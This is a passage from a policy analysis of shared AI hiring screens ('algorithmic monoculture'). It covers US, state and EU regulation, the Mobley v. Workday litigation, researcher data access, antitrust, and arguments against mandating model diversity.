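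Federal enforcement has weakened. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate-impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order cannot repeal the Civil Rights Act, so applicants can still sue. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the EEOC had not sued any employer over the use of AI, so the order's direct effect on AI cases may be small.

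New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since 2023, requires a yearly independent bias audit of some automated hiring tools and notice to applicants. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion, and employers largely decide whether their tools qualify. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law or is not covered by it. Penalties reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found the city's enforcement ineffective.

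The city's guidance also lets a vendor give an auditor past results from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues interpret the guidance's worked example as merging all the data, which could hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as pooling did at pymetrics.

State rules also mostly concern discrimination. California's civil-rights regulations have applied expressly to automated hiring systems since October 2025 and require employers to keep the related records for four years. The state's privacy regulator has separate rules on automated decisions, including notices to applicants, that businesses must follow from January 2027. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but legislators postponed it so they could revise it. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force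 since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep technical records and design for human oversight, and employers will have to assign people to oversee them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but will now apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027 because of an amendment reported in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

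The Act treats each hiring system separately, so a provider could comply fully even if every employer in a sector bought its product. However, the number of business users is one of the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. Those duties concern large-scale harm in general and do not limit how many employers may rely on one model.

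### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, filed in California in 2023, is the leading test of whether a vendor can be held liable for screening applicants for many employers. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer rejected him. He alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated by race, age and disability.

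In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue. Federal discrimination law covers employers and their agents. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She found it plausible that employers had delegated this task to Workday, partly because one rejection came less than an hour after Mobley applied at 12:55 a.m. She did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers.

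Lin supported her reading with an imagined case in which a vendor programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers do not know, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the vendor could not be liable as an agent, it appeared that nobody would be liable.

In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) treats Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy" that applicants to different employers can challenge together, even if those employers gave its recommendations different weight. This is the part of the case closest to algorithmic monoculture. But the standard for preliminary certification is low, and Lin relied mainly on the applicants' allegations. Workday told the court that employers had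 rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Workday had argued that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held the opposite, according to HR Dive. In June she ruled that California law can apply to applicants in other states because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July she refused to let Workday take the age-law question to the appeals court before the case ends,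 according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. It argues there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those 15,000 people. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from employers that had not enabled the disputed features. If so, the applicants' experience alone cannot show that shared AI caused the rejections. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

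Even a complete victory for the applicants would not create a rule requiring diverse screening. A 30-year-old white man rejected 100 times by the same software would have no claim unless he could point to another protected trait. Liability might also lead vendors to adopt whichever model has the best legal record, which would make their screens more alike.

### Monitoring and access to data

Bommasani and colleagues recommend better measurement but don't ask for a cap. Besides audits by position, they want agencies to strengthen market surveillance and track how widespread algorithmic monoculture is. They also want legislators to consider guaranteeing researchers access to hiring data.

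Existing American data cannot show systemic rejection. Companies with at least 100 employees report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC every year, but the reports contain only totals, so nobody can follow one applicant from employer to employer. Household surveys measure how long people look for work but don't record which software rejected them. Vendors have the best records, because one vendor may see the same person apply to many companies. An agency could calculate systemic rejection from a coded ID for each applicant, the position, the date, the model version and the result. To compare different vendors' decisions about the same person, it would need IDs that match across vendors, which would increase the privacy risk.

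Lawsuits are an unreliable way to get this information. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in the Workday case ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data because its lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could discourage other vendors from voluntarily sharing data the way pymetrics did. They point to a possible model in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million EU users to give researchers access to data.

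Monitoring would also reveal the risk that a long outage at a vendor serving thousands of employers could force all of them to delay hiring at once, whether or not the vendor's models reject the same people.

### Shared algorithms and competition law

Competing employers are not allowed to agree on what wages to pay. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that employers might also compete less for workers if they rely on the same vendor, especially if the vendor trains its models on their pooled data.

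The closest formal analysis is about pricing. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models firms that use algorithms to predict what each customer will pay. It finds that consumers lose as the firms' predictions become more correlated, and that firms may even accept less accurate predictions to increase that correlation. For example, suppose each of two shops quotes a customer the high price half the time. The customer gets two high quotes 25% of the time if the shops' algorithms are independent, but 50% of the time if they share one. Each shop's average price is the same in both cases, but customers of shops that share an algorithm are less likely to get a low quote from either.

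Hiring only partly resembles this. A shared screen leaves some applicants with no offers, but it gives those who pass more offers at once, which could raise their pay. No evidence yet shows that shared screening lowers wages overall.

American antitrust law also usually requires proof of an agreement that restrains competition. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that competing Las Vegas hotels did not break the law merely by each licensing the same pricing software. Employers that separately buy the same screen are probably in a similar position, unless they also agree to follow its results or use it to exchange confidential information about pay.

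### The case against a mandate

A mandate could make screening less accurate. Suppose the best model wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants and three competitors each wrongly reject 20%. If a cap spreads four employers across the four models, the average rate of wrong rejection rises from 10% to 17.5%. When all four employers use the best model, a suitable person who applies to all of them has a 10% chance of being rejected everywhere. Under the cap, that chance falls to 0.08% if the models' errors are independent. But if the weaker models wrongly reject everyone the best one does, plus others, the chance stays at 10% and the cap only adds wrong rejections. The overlap in errors between competing companies' language models falls between these extremes, so a regulator would need to measure it to tell whether a cap would help.

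More models also mean more audits, which would reduce the advantage that Hedden and Raghavan see in checking a single algorithm for discrimination. If a screen passes 60% of one group and 48% of another, an auditor needs roughly 270 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With ten separate screens, the auditor would need that many for each screen. The advantage of a single algorithm is smaller when one vendor trains many models, as pymetrics did, because the auditor has to test them separately anyway.

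There is also little evidence of net harm. The pymetrics study had no data on job performance or on who eventually found work. If employers fill the same number of jobs either way, a mandate would lead them to hire some applicants instead of others, and nobody has measured whether the applicants it helped would be the better workers.

American bans on credit checks in hiring are the closest example of a law that took a shared signal away from employers. They helped job seekers in financial distress, but by one estimate they hurt Black job seekers. Employers that had to give up a shared AI screen might likewise turn to degrees, years of experience or personal referrals. A trial in a few sectors or regions could show what employers would use instead before a legislature imposed the rule on everyone.
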